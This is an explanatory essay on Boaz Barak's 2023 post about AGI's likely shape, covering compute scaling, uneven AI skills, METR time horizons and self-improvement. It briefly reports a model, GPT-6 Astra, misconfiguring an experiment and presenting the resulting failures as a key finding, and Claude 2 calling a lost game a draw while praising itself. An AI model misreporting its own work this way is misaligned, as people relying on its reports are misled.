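# Boaz Barak's "The shape of AGI: Cartoons and back of envelope"

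## What the post claims and where it came from

*The shape of AGI: Cartoons and back of envelope* (2023) is an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak about the form artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely to take and its economic effects. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people now do at a computer. Barak argues that AI systems will remain "incomparable" to humans long after AGI arrives, meaning better than people at some things and worse at others. He therefore expects firms to reorganize work around AI and doubts that they will simply replace workers with machines. His argument rests on sketched curves and rough arithmetic. He leaves aside when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it may be.

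Barak published the essay on 17 July 2023 on Windows on Theory, a blog about theoretical computer science. He posted it the same day on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers who study the risks of advanced AI, where it drew 19 comments. It is one of several essays on AI that he wrote between late 2022 and August 2023.

Barak was then a professor at Harvard. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), he received his doctorate from the Weizmann Institute of Science in 2004 with a thesis on cryptography, then worked at Princeton and Microsoft Research. In January 2024, about six months after the essay appeared, he joined OpenAI, where he works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Since autumn 2025 he has divided his time between Harvard and OpenAI. Much of his earlier research was in computational complexity, the study of how much calculation a problem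 requires even with the best method. The essay reflects this background when he suggests that intelligence may simply need a great deal of calculation.

### Compute and logarithms

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One multiplication, such as 2.5 × 1.3, is one FLOP. The total number of FLOPs is easy to confuse with the rate, which is FLOPs per second. A chip that runs at a trillion FLOPs per second performs 60 trillion FLOPs in a minute.

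An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the step from 5 to 500 is two orders of magnitude. The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power of ten that gives it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Suppose a model's test score rises with the logarithm of compute, and ten times the compute lifts the score from 50 to 60. Then a score of 70 takes a hundred times the original compute, and a score of 80 takes a thousand times. Barak's argument relies heavily on this pattern.

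### The forecasts of the time

Barak begins with three attempts to predict the course of AI. Ajeya Cotra wrote the oldest in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimates of the necessary compute on biology.

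Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 explainer by the blogger Scott Alexander, goes through the arithmetic. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses. If each fires about once a second, and each firing counts as about one FLOP, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. A person turns 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOPs for a lifetime of learning. For evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons (10¹⁶ seconds) by the number of animals alive at any moment (10²⁰) and the compute of a typical animal, in effect a nematode worm (10⁵ FLOPs per second), to get 10⁴¹ FLOPs.

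Those two totals differ by seventeen orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that Cotra raised the lower one, the lifetime estimate, to about 10²⁸ and gave it a weight of only 5%. She was right to distrust the raw count, because GPT-4 was not AGI even though, by Barak's figures, OpenAI used about 10²⁵ FLOPs to train it, ten times the lifetime total. Cotra's overall median was 2052. Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved to a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

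Tom Davidson studied the pace of AI progress, rather than the date Cotra asked about, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He estimated how long AI would take to go from being readily able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. He measured this gap in effective compute, which treats better algorithms as if they were extra compute. If a FLOP spent with 2025 software achieves as much as ten FLOPs with 2020 software, it counts as ten. His best guess was that the gap is four orders of magnitude, which developers would need eight years to close at half an order of magnitude a year. His full simulation also allows for AI that speeds up AI research, and the median time falls to three years. He put the median date for AGI at 2043 and guessed that AI far beyond humans would follow in less than a year.

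Barak counted 16 main parameters and 51 additional ones in this simulation. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can change them.

The third forecast, Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), extrapolated existing trends to predict what large language models would be able to do in 2030. Steinhardt expected them to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and to process words five times as fast as a person. He also expected the developer of such a model to have enough compute for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. He warned against picturing the model as a "sped-up human", because it would have a different mix of skills and would fail at some tasks that people find easy.

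Barak says little about why he preferred cartoons, but it was probably because he held that nobody knew how much compute AGI would require or what would happen when training data ran short, and a simulation with 67 inputs depends on guesses about such things. He was also writing about the form AI would take rather than when it would arrive, and a claim about its form can be right even if the date is off by a decade.

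Later events support the caution. In 2026, Alexander found in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of Cotra's premises had held up. But she had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was nearer 200%, and that error alone made her date about twenty years too late. Cartoons avoid this kind of failure, but a curve is hard to prove wrong when its axes have no numbers.

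### The 2022 forerunner

Barak had tried numbers himself a year earlier. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), he noted that people used "AGI" for at least four different things:

- a system that gets top marks on benchmarks such as the SAT and IQ tests, and passes a Turing test by convincing people in conversation that it is human;
- a system that could work as an above-average employee in many industries, at least in remote jobs;
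- AI in such wide use that it replaces a large fraction of workers or radically changes what they do;
- a conscious, malicious or superintelligent machine.

Barak called success on tests a "parlor trick" and thought the most extreme scenarios were too speculative for arithmetic. That left two scenarios, one in which AI works as a capable employee and one in which it transforms the economy. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that developers could reach these just by making language models bigger, and asked how much bigger the models would need to be.

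Barak's answer was at least 10 to 100 times, which he called an extremely rough estimate. He based it partly on BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models, which he thought would take a model at least ten times the size of Google's PaLM to solve fully. PaLM had about half a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Another reason was that long tasks require high reliability. If a model is right 95% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Memory was also a problem, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could take in only about three pages of text at once, while an employee has to remember what happened last week.

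Training cost grows with the square of a model's size, because a model ten times as large needs ten times the calculation for each word it processes and about ten times as much training text to make good use of the extra size. Barak took GPT-3 as a model of 100 billion parameters that cost $5 million to train. A model of 10 trillion parameters is 100 times as large, so it would cost 10,000 times as much, or $50 billion. A model of 100 trillion parameters would cost $5 trillion. Barak remarked that a system that cost more than $100 billion to train might never get built. He also estimated that running the 10-trillion-parameter model would cost $100 to $1,000 for each hour of simulated human work, and that running the 100-trillion-parameter model would cost ten times that.

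These prices now look far too high as estimates of what a given level of ability costs. Barak based them on 2022 hardware, as he said. Alexander reports that the compute available for training has since grown 3.6-fold a year, while better algorithms have made each unit of compute 3 times as productive each year. Four years of such algorithmic improvement would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 80, bringing $50 billion down to about $600 million and $5 trillion down to about $60 billion, before any saving from cheaper chips. This correction is crude because algorithms have not improved equally for every task. It also leaves out the substantial gains developers made from 2024 by letting models compute for longer before they answer. Barak had not ruled out any of these developments. He listed cheaper training among the open problems and concluded that useful general AI would take more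 than scale.

An early version of the post's idea appears in the 2022 essay. Barak quoted a 1970 interview in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with average human intelligence that would teach itself, and said, "In a few months, it will be at genius level". Barak thought many people still reason this way and suppose that a machine as able as a sixth-grader would become a virtual Einstein within a year. He thought a better guess was that it would become a virtual seventh-grader in that time, because performance on many tests rises with the logarithm of a model's size.

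### The definition and the thesis

In the 2023 essay, Barak defined AGI as a system that can perform most of the tasks in most of today's remote jobs better than the median worker, which is close to the capable employee of 2022. He added that the exact definition matters little because AGI will arrive gradually.

Barak's definition of AGI matters more than he allowed. It uses the word "most" twice, and each use leaves room for things the system does badly. Davidson's AGI can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, so it has almost no cognitive weaknesses for people to make up for. Barak's thesis that AI will stay incomparable to humans after AGI is plausible under his own definition but close to contradictory under Davidson's.

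The ordinary mathematical sense of "incomparable" fits the essay, which doesn't formally define this term either. Two things are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other in every respect, as when one job candidate speaks better French and another keeps better accounts. Barak's main claim is that AI and humans will be incomparable for an extended period after AGI, and that this period may well last longer than the time it takes to reach AGI.

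How bold this claim is depends on the year Barak counts from, which he does not give. If he counts from 2023 and AGI arrives in 2043, Davidson's median year, the incomparable period would run past 2063. If AGI arrives in 2030, the date Davidson's model gives when updated with recent data, the period need only run past 2037. So the sooner AGI comes, the weaker the claim is. If he counts from the 1950s, when AI research began, the period would last most of a century.

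The argument has four steps:

1. **Capability rises with the logarithm of compute.** A model with twice or even ten times the compute of its predecessor is only modestly better, so AI will not leap from novice to superhuman in a year or two.
2. **Ability has many dimensions.** A chess player's strength fits in one number. General intelligence does not, and neither does the ability to do a particular job.
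3. **AI will therefore long be better than people at some skills and worse at others.** A system that matches human workers on average does so through a mixture of strengths and weaknesses, and more compute improves some skills more than others.
4. **Work will therefore be reorganised around AI.** Barak expects large gains in productivity, but no "drop-in replacements", meaning AI systems that could take over a worker's job while everything around the job stayed as it was.

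The argument depends on both slow growth and uneven skills. If ability had a single dimension, slow growth would only delay the point when AI passed people at everything. If growth were fast, uneven skills would hardly matter, because AI's weakest skill would pass the human level soon after its strongest. Barak must also assume that self-improvement, the use of AI to design better AI, does not bend the growth curve sharply upward. He expects it to speed up progress without changing the curve's shape.

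The conclusion about work also needs a premise about firms. Most jobs consist of many tasks, and if a machine does nine-tenths of them, somebody still has to do the rest.

The idea that AI's skills would be uneven was not new in July 2023. A reader who later reviewed *The shape of AGI* on LessWrong thought many others had made the point, though none so succinctly. Steinhardt had made it a month earlier and drawn a much more dramatic conclusion. He thought that a model with odd gaps in its abilities could still outcompete most professional mathematicians by 2030, and produce ten times their yearly output every few days. Barak and Steinhardt could both be right that skills will be uneven, but they disagree about how much effect a machine can have while it is still worse than people at some things.

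## Does capability grow only with the logarithm of compute?

Barak's essay on Windows on Theory opens with two sketches. The left one shows capability rising in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis. The right one shows how much compute a "moonshot investment" of hundreds of billions of dollars could buy in a given year, which grows exponentially until it reaches the level AGI requires. Barak expected this amount to grow tenfold every 5 to 10 years, with some allowance for better algorithms. If Moore's law is taken to mean that compute per dollar doubles every two years, it gives a tenfold increase in just under seven years.

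Together the sketches give steady progress. Let C be capability, F the compute in FLOPs and t the time in years:

C = a + b · log₁₀ F

F = F₀ · 10^(t/T)

Here a is a constant, b is the capability that each tenfold increase in compute adds, F₀ is the compute available at the start, and T is the number of years a tenfold increase takes. Substituting for F gives

C = (a + b · log₁₀ F₀) + (b/T) · t

Compute grows exponentially and capability grows with its logarithm, so capability rises in a straight line, by b/T every year. If ten times the compute adds 10 points to a test score (b) and takes seven years to arrive (T), the score rises by about 1.4 points a year for as long as both patterns last. Barak expected AI to reach AGI because this line has no ceiling.

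He drew two ways the line could bend. Progress could flatten if developers ran into an obstacle, such as running out of training data, or turn upward if self-improvement began near the level of AGI.

No data wall has appeared so far. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, a November 2025 essay, Barak wrote that he does not believe in one. He thought that more text of the same kind brings diminishing returns, but that the advances of recent years had mostly come from other sources. He allowed that progress could still slow if models have to learn by running experiments or acting in the physical world, though he saw no sign of a slowdown yet.

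### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

Barak based his case for a shallow line on one pair of models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By the estimates he used, training took about 10²³ FLOPs for GPT-3.5 and about 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a hundred times as many. He compared the two on standard benchmarks, exams written for people, questions designed to draw out false answers, and random systems of linear equations with one to four unknowns. GPT-4 was clearly better, but the two models' abilities overlapped a good deal. Barak likened the gap to the one between a college student and a high-school student, and thought it was nothing like the one between a human and a chimpanzee.

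If capability grows with the logarithm of compute, multiplying compute by a given factor always produces the same gain. The hundredfold increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is two orders of magnitude, and a doubling is about 0.3 of one, so a doubling covers 0.3/2, or 15%, of the distance between them. A tenfold increase covers half. Moore's law doubles compute in two years, which therefore gives about a seventh of the step from high school to college.

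The comparison supports this verdict better than it supports the line. Any two points lie on a straight line, so a single pair of models cannot distinguish a logarithm from another curve. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth. A law firm choosing between them would not have considered that difference modest. Barak acknowledged that some skills stay at chance level until compute crosses a threshold, but replied that even these skills then improve over orders of magnitude of compute, and that performance on a job averages over many skills.

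### The pace since 2023

At Barak's rate, a hundredfold increase in compute takes 10 to 20 years. But in his 2025 essay he cited Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used to train models has been doubling every six months. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, which would take about 3.3 years at that pace.

Barak's rate in 2023 was for a fixed sum of money, while Epoch AI's includes growth in developers' spending. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold each year, and Moore's law accounts for a factor of about 1.4. The remaining factor of nearly three must come mostly from bigger budgets, which cannot triple every year for long. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3.3 trillion in ten years. Barak wrote that exponential growth in inputs "quickly becomes impossible" to sustain, although he added that investment showed no sign of slowing.

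Barak's rate was too slow even with spending held constant. He meant it to allow for better algorithms, but they have improved much faster than he assumed. Alexander reports that they triple the value of each FLOP every year. If so, and if hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, a fixed budget buys about 4.2 times as much effective compute each year. At that rate, effective compute grows tenfold in about 1.6 years, roughly three to six times as fast as Barak expected.

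Counting rising budgets, effective compute has grown tenfold a year or slightly more. At that rate, developers take a step as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 about every two years, while a teenager needs about four years to get from high school to college. This is still not a leap from novice to superhuman, and the shape of Barak's line could be right even though he had the speed wrong. But anyone who found the line reassuring in 2023 was relying partly on its slower speed.

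### What counts as a unit of capability

The shape is harder to test, because Barak's vertical axis has no unit. The best-known attempt to supply one is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives a model each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, this was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% time horizon was 26 minutes. These figures measure a task's difficulty by how long people need to do it, and models usually finish the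 tasks they can do several times faster.

The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Growth has since been faster. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that January 2026 revision, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months.

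Whether capability grows "only" with the logarithm of compute depends on whether one counts hours or doublings. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, as Barak drew it, but in ordinary hours the same data form an exponential curve that looks like an explosion. If the horizon doubles every seven months while training compute doubles every six, each tenfold increase in compute has come with a horizon about seven times as long. Measured in hours, capability has therefore risen almost in proportion to compute, and at the more recent pace it has risen faster than compute. Data, staff and algorithms grew at the same time, so the rise was not due to compute alone.

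There is a good case for measuring progress in doublings of task length rather than in hours. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could handle tasks of just under five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, tasks of about twelve. Measured in hours, that one update was a bigger advance than all of AI's progress up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* suggests treating task length as the exponential of something like a chess rating. On that view, the rating is the natural scale, and it rises linearly. But employers pay for hours of work, and a model that can do a week's project may be only slightly cleverer than one that can do an afternoon's, yet far more useful.

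Barak has used both scales. In 2023 he drew a straight line, and in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) he wrote of "exponential improvements in capabilities" and pointed to METR's graph. The two are consistent because a straight line in doublings is an exponential in hours, but someone who read only the first essay would get a very different idea of how fast AI is moving from someone who read only the second.

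A forecast of when models will handle tasks of a particular length doesn't depend on whether the time horizon is plotted on a linear or logarithmic scale. Going from Opus 4.6's horizon of twelve hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. Starting from February 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in the spring of 2028 if it doubles every seven months, or in the late spring of 2027 if it doubles every four.

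### How far to trust the trend

METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours, and better than a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve because the growth had shown no sign of slowing.

The individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks alone often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Long tasks are scarce. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November,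 METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Still, the trend has tended to be faster than forecasters expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls a median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026, which was already above the long-run trend. Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours early that year.

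A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and most jobs are messier. Barak accepted in 2025 that a "messiness tax" reduces what models can do outside the laboratory, but he thought it might be constant. If the real tasks that models can handle are always a tenth as long as the benchmark tasks they can handle, then real horizons lag behind but double just as fast.

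Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the horizons inferred from the models' benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google observed. A constant factor of 33 would delay Barak's line by about five doublings, or between 20 months and three years, without changing its slope. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. If that continues, the tax is rising and progress in real work is slower than the trend in METR's graph. Four months of data from one company are too little to settle the matter, but more data of this kind could.

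### Do emergent skills compound?

A reader of Barak's blog argued that the logarithmic line underestimates progress. Larger models, the reader said, learn to work through problems step by step, use tools and check their own answers, and these skills help them use their other skills. The reader's example was MATH, a set of competition problems. In 2021, Steinhardt's research group found that versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 scored below 7% on it, and calculated that, unless algorithms improved, a score of 40% would take a model with 10³⁵ parameters, about 10²⁴ times as many as GPT-3. Two years later, GPT-4 scored 73% using a tool that runs code.

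Barak agreed that scale unlocks such skills, and said this was why he expected capability to rise faster over time than Moore's law alone would imply, but he did not think it changed the shape of the graph. He argued that MATH suited his case because neural networks are extremely bad at calculation. They need trillions of floating-point operations to multiply two three-digit numbers and often get the answer wrong, so a tool helps them enormously, much as a $10 calculator helps a person. He also thought developers would have to keep finding such ideas just to sustain the exponential growth.

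Another reader, on LessWrong, suggested that a turning point might come before self-improvement, when models could gain new capabilities while in use. Barak answered that some of this had already happened, and that plots of such abilities against compute or model size always use a logarithmic horizontal axis.

His replies are reasonable, but they make the line harder to refute. If every new technique counts as extra effective compute, then any jump in capability can be attributed to a jump in compute. MATH also shows that effective compute is not a single quantity. On the 2021 extrapolation, tools and step-by-step reasoning were equivalent to more than 24 orders of magnitude of effective compute, while for writing a poem they may add almost nothing. The logarithmic pattern fairly describes what happens when developers make the same kind of model bigger, but it was a poor guide to when a model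 would pass 40% on MATH, because developers also changed the method.

### Self-improvement

Barak's 2023 baseline was that self-improvement speeds up progress along an unchanged curve, which means it shrinks T in the formula above. If AI doubles the speed of research and then has no further effect, T halves and the line becomes twice as steep but stays straight. For the line to curve upward, gains in capability must keep shortening T. For instance, if the yearly gain b/T rises in proportion to C, capability grows exponentially even on Barak's own scale. That could bring a fast takeoff, a rapid passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans. But Barak expected improvements to become harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which would counteract this growth. If they get harder to find as quickly as AI gets better at finding them, T does not change.

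A LessWrong reader called this an important assumption and asked whether it was correct. Barak conceded that self-improvement probably deserved its own post, and said that anyone who expects it to become exponential can apply his argument to the period before then. He also gave two reasons to doubt that it will.

One was that there are probably limits to how much intelligence a FLOP can yield. Barak did not believe that a small program could match a human mind, and because AI and evolution seemed to have arrived at similar amounts of computation, he thought existing methods might not be far from the limit. But the amounts are similar only if we compare GPT-4's training with the 10²⁴ FLOPs of a human lifetime and leave out the 10⁴¹ of evolution, and GPT-4 was not a human's equal. Later progress is also evidence against his view. If algorithms have tripled the value of a FLOP every year, by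 mid-2026 developers needed only about 1/27 as much compute for the same result as when he wrote. The methods of 2023 were therefore not close to the limit, though there may well be one.

His other reason was that AI systems doing AI research could not be ranked against human researchers on a single scale, and the same would be true in any other profession. After 25 years in research, Barak thought it "dead wrong" to rank even researchers that way. AI would automate some parts of the work and people would do the rest. The reader proposed covering the gaps with teams of varied AI agents. Barak doubted this would work, because asking a model to play different characters varies its style more than its abilities. GPT-4 could not recognize a winning move at tic-tac-toe even when he told it to play like the mathematician Terence Tao.

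The concession weakens Barak's argument more than he seems to have noticed. AI research is largely work that people can do at a computer, so a system that meets his definition of AGI may well be able to do most of it. Self-improvement would then become strong at about the time AGI arrives, which is when his long period of incomparability is supposed to begin. His argument holds only until then, so it gives little support for his view of the decades that follow. For those decades, he has to rely on his second reason, that AI will remain bad at some essential part of research.

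He has since become less definite. In November 2025 he wrote that nobody knew whether automating AI development would lead to a singularity, a steeper slope or a one-time boost, or would just help keep the existing exponential going. Only a singularity would completely contradict his 2023 picture. By March 2026 he thought that "if you squint" the curve might recently have begun to bend upward, as developers started using AI to speed up their own work.

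Self-improvement is not the only possible cause of such a bend. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers could increase their spending on it quickly because they started from a low level. The analysis predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute. At least part of the bend would then be a one-time boost.

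More direct evidence comes from METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress. If the speedup stays at a factor of two, it gives a steeper slope of the kind Barak predicted. A fast takeoff would require the factor to keep growing. Outsiders cannot judge the finding well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain how to interpret it.

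METR's November tests give some support to Barak's second reason. Its researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, a routine part of the researchers' own job, and found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this weakness to training by reinforcement learning, which works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but much less well for decisions such as which research direction to pursue, where success may take months to show. As long as people have to make those decisions, they will limit how much research can speed up, however quickly models write the code.

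## Is there a single scale of intelligence?

Barak argued that chess and Go are misleading examples of how AI will progress in other intellectual jobs. In the early 2010s the best Go programs played like strong amateurs, and by 2017 one had beaten the world's top player. People now have nothing to add to such a program's moves. Barak thought it natural to expect AI to pass just as quickly from novice to complete dominance in every intellectual job. He didn't rely on slow growth alone to argue against this, because slow growth would only delay that outcome.

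Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result: if player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 rating points therefore means scoring about ten points for every one the opponent gets. One number is enough because only the result counts. Playing endgames badly doesn't lower a program's rating if it always wins before the endgame. In most jobs, a weakness like this matters more. An accountant who knows tax law perfectly but misreads clients' emails will lose most of their clients.

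### "Silicon humans"

In his Windows on Theory essay, Barak expected language models to have uneven skills because developers train them very differently from how people learn. A model learns from far more text than anyone could read, and the aim is to encode the knowledge of humanity rather than to imitate one person. He concluded that models are not "silicon humans", even when their average performance matches a college student's.

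Barak reports that GPT-4 scored above the median on 20 AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. Yet it lost at Tic-Tac-Toe even when instructed to play optimally, and did not recognize that it had lost. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, also lost, but its reply called the game a draw and praised its own AI capabilities. An examiner can safely assume that a student who passes calculus can also follow a children's game, because these skills go together in people, but that assumption did not hold for GPT-4.

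Barak drew two cartoons of how models perform. In the "naive scenario", models perform first like a student, then a professional, then an expert. In "actual performance", GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spread across all these levels, even within one subject. When a LessWrong reader couldn't tell what the vertical axis measured, Barak explained that he had in mind a histogram of the probability that a model solves a task at each level of quality.

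The spread in the quality of a model's answers matters as much as the average. Suppose a beginner's answer scores 0, a student's 50 and an expert's 100. A model that always answers like a student averages 50, and so does a model that answers half the questions like an expert and half like a beginner. An employer could give the first model routine work without supervising it, but would have to check everything the second one produced.

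Barak expected developers to fix some of these "kinks", and they have. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a hard strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Epoch AI also finds that leading models since GPT-6 Astra have averaged above the median human at a complex board game.

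The weaknesses that remain are harder to describe. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, where AGI means matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He says its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". When he asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, he found no major errors. But the first version was joyless and the second was a childish game with bells to ring, and the model identified neither problem until he complained.

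GPT-6 Astra made a mistake more like the one at Tic-Tac-Toe. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Running an experiment is much harder than playing Tic-Tac-Toe, but in both cases the model did not detect that something had gone wrong.

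### Averaging over many skills

Barak claimed that sudden gains in single skills average out across a job. He illustrated this with five random sigmoids, or S-shaped curves, whose average rises more gently than any of them.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let x be the base-ten logarithm of training compute, and let m be the value of x at which a model's score on some skill reaches 50%. Then let the score be

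s(x) = 1 / (1 + 81^(m − x))

With the number 81, the score rises from 10% to 90% over exactly one order of magnitude. Five skills might have midpoints at 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOPs. The last column of the table gives the chance of success at a job that needs all five at once, if each score is the chance that the skill doesn't fail and failures are independent.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Average of the five skills | Success at a job that needs all five |
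|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 10% | about 0% |
| 10²³ | 30% | about 0% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | about 0% |
| 10²⁵ | 70% | 0.6% |
| 10²⁶ | 90% | 49% |
| 10²⁷ | over 99% | 99% |

The average rises from 10% to 90% over about four orders of magnitude, gaining about 20 points with each one, while a single skill makes the same rise in about one. Skills that each appear abruptly can therefore combine to produce the straight line in Barak's first sketch. He also made this point in reply to the LessWrong reader who asked about abilities that models gain while in use.

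This depends on the midpoints being spread out. If all five skills had their midpoint at 10²⁴, the average would be as steep as each curve, and the job would go from 10% to 90% within one order of magnitude. That could happen if the skills all relied on a common ability, such as keeping track of a long chain of reasoning.

An average is also the wrong measure for a job that needs every skill. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the model in the table averages 70% but almost never succeeds at such a job because of its weakest skill. This supports Barak's view that a model with impressive average scores may be unable to replace anyone. But once the weakest skill improves, success at the job rises from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows about tenfold, which takes roughly a year at the recent rate. His averaging argument doesn't rule out such a rapid rise.

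### Surges or gradual progress

How the midpoints are spread in practice is an empirical question. A reader raised it in a favorable review of Barak's essay, written for LessWrong's retrospective on 2023 posts. The reader thought the mixture of superhuman and poor skills deserved more attention, and asked whether AI improves steadily at all tasks or suddenly at particular ones.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. MIT FutureTech announced the study on 2 April 2026 in *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), and Mertens and colleagues updated the results in July. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", success improves gradually on tasks of all lengths.

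The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which were 11,768 of the 18,786 listed. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to each example on a nine-point scale, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The July version covers 6,648 tasks and about 61,000 ratings.

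About 60% of the answers scored at least 7. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate only from 60% to about 53%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculate for METR's tasks, it would fall to about 34%. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. The best models succeeded at about 60% of 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues expect 88% to 97% success on most of these tasks by 2030, though they consider this an upper bound because growth in compute may slow.

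This is good evidence that AI will not master text-based work as a whole within a single year, but weaker evidence about individual skills. Each task received at most ten ratings, far too few to trace its curve. Averaged over thousands of tasks, sudden jumps at different times would produce the same gentle slope as slow improvement on each task, as Barak's argument predicts. The researchers found similarly gentle slopes when they looked at models and job families separately, but a job family still mixes many tasks.

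The study gives less support to Barak's picture of very uneven skills. Success rates ranged only from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks a model could do in text. Newer models also improved by similar amounts in nearly every field. However, the examples contained all the information a model needed, and none required it to open files, use software or deal with people over several exchanges. MIT FutureTech itself cited findings that AI was still failing at over 95% of remote freelance projects. A project needs many skills at once, so AI can often succeed at separate tasks and still fail at nearly all projects.

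### Ranking researchers, models and tasks

Barak rejected an Elo-like ranking of researchers in an exchange with a LessWrong reader about self-improvement. He also doubted that a team of AI agents playing different characters would gain new abilities. The reader confirmed that GPT-4 still could not recognize a winning move at Tic-Tac-Toe with its code-running tool switched on, but thought that prompts with technical texts and examples of reasoning might achieve more than prompts that just name a famous person.

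Barak was probably right about characters, but his reply does not cover a team of models from different companies, which do differ in ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, by subject. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. A team with both models could use the better one for each task, but it would still lack any skill that both models lack. In research, the missing skills may include judging which results matter.

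Barak has used a single scale himself. In June 2023, a month before *The shape of AGI*, he called FLOPs the "local unit of intelligence" for language models. By "local" he meant that the measure works only among well-trained models of the same general design. He compared it to money, which measures wealth reasonably well within one country at one time. He did not think any such number could rank humans, elephants and GPT-4.

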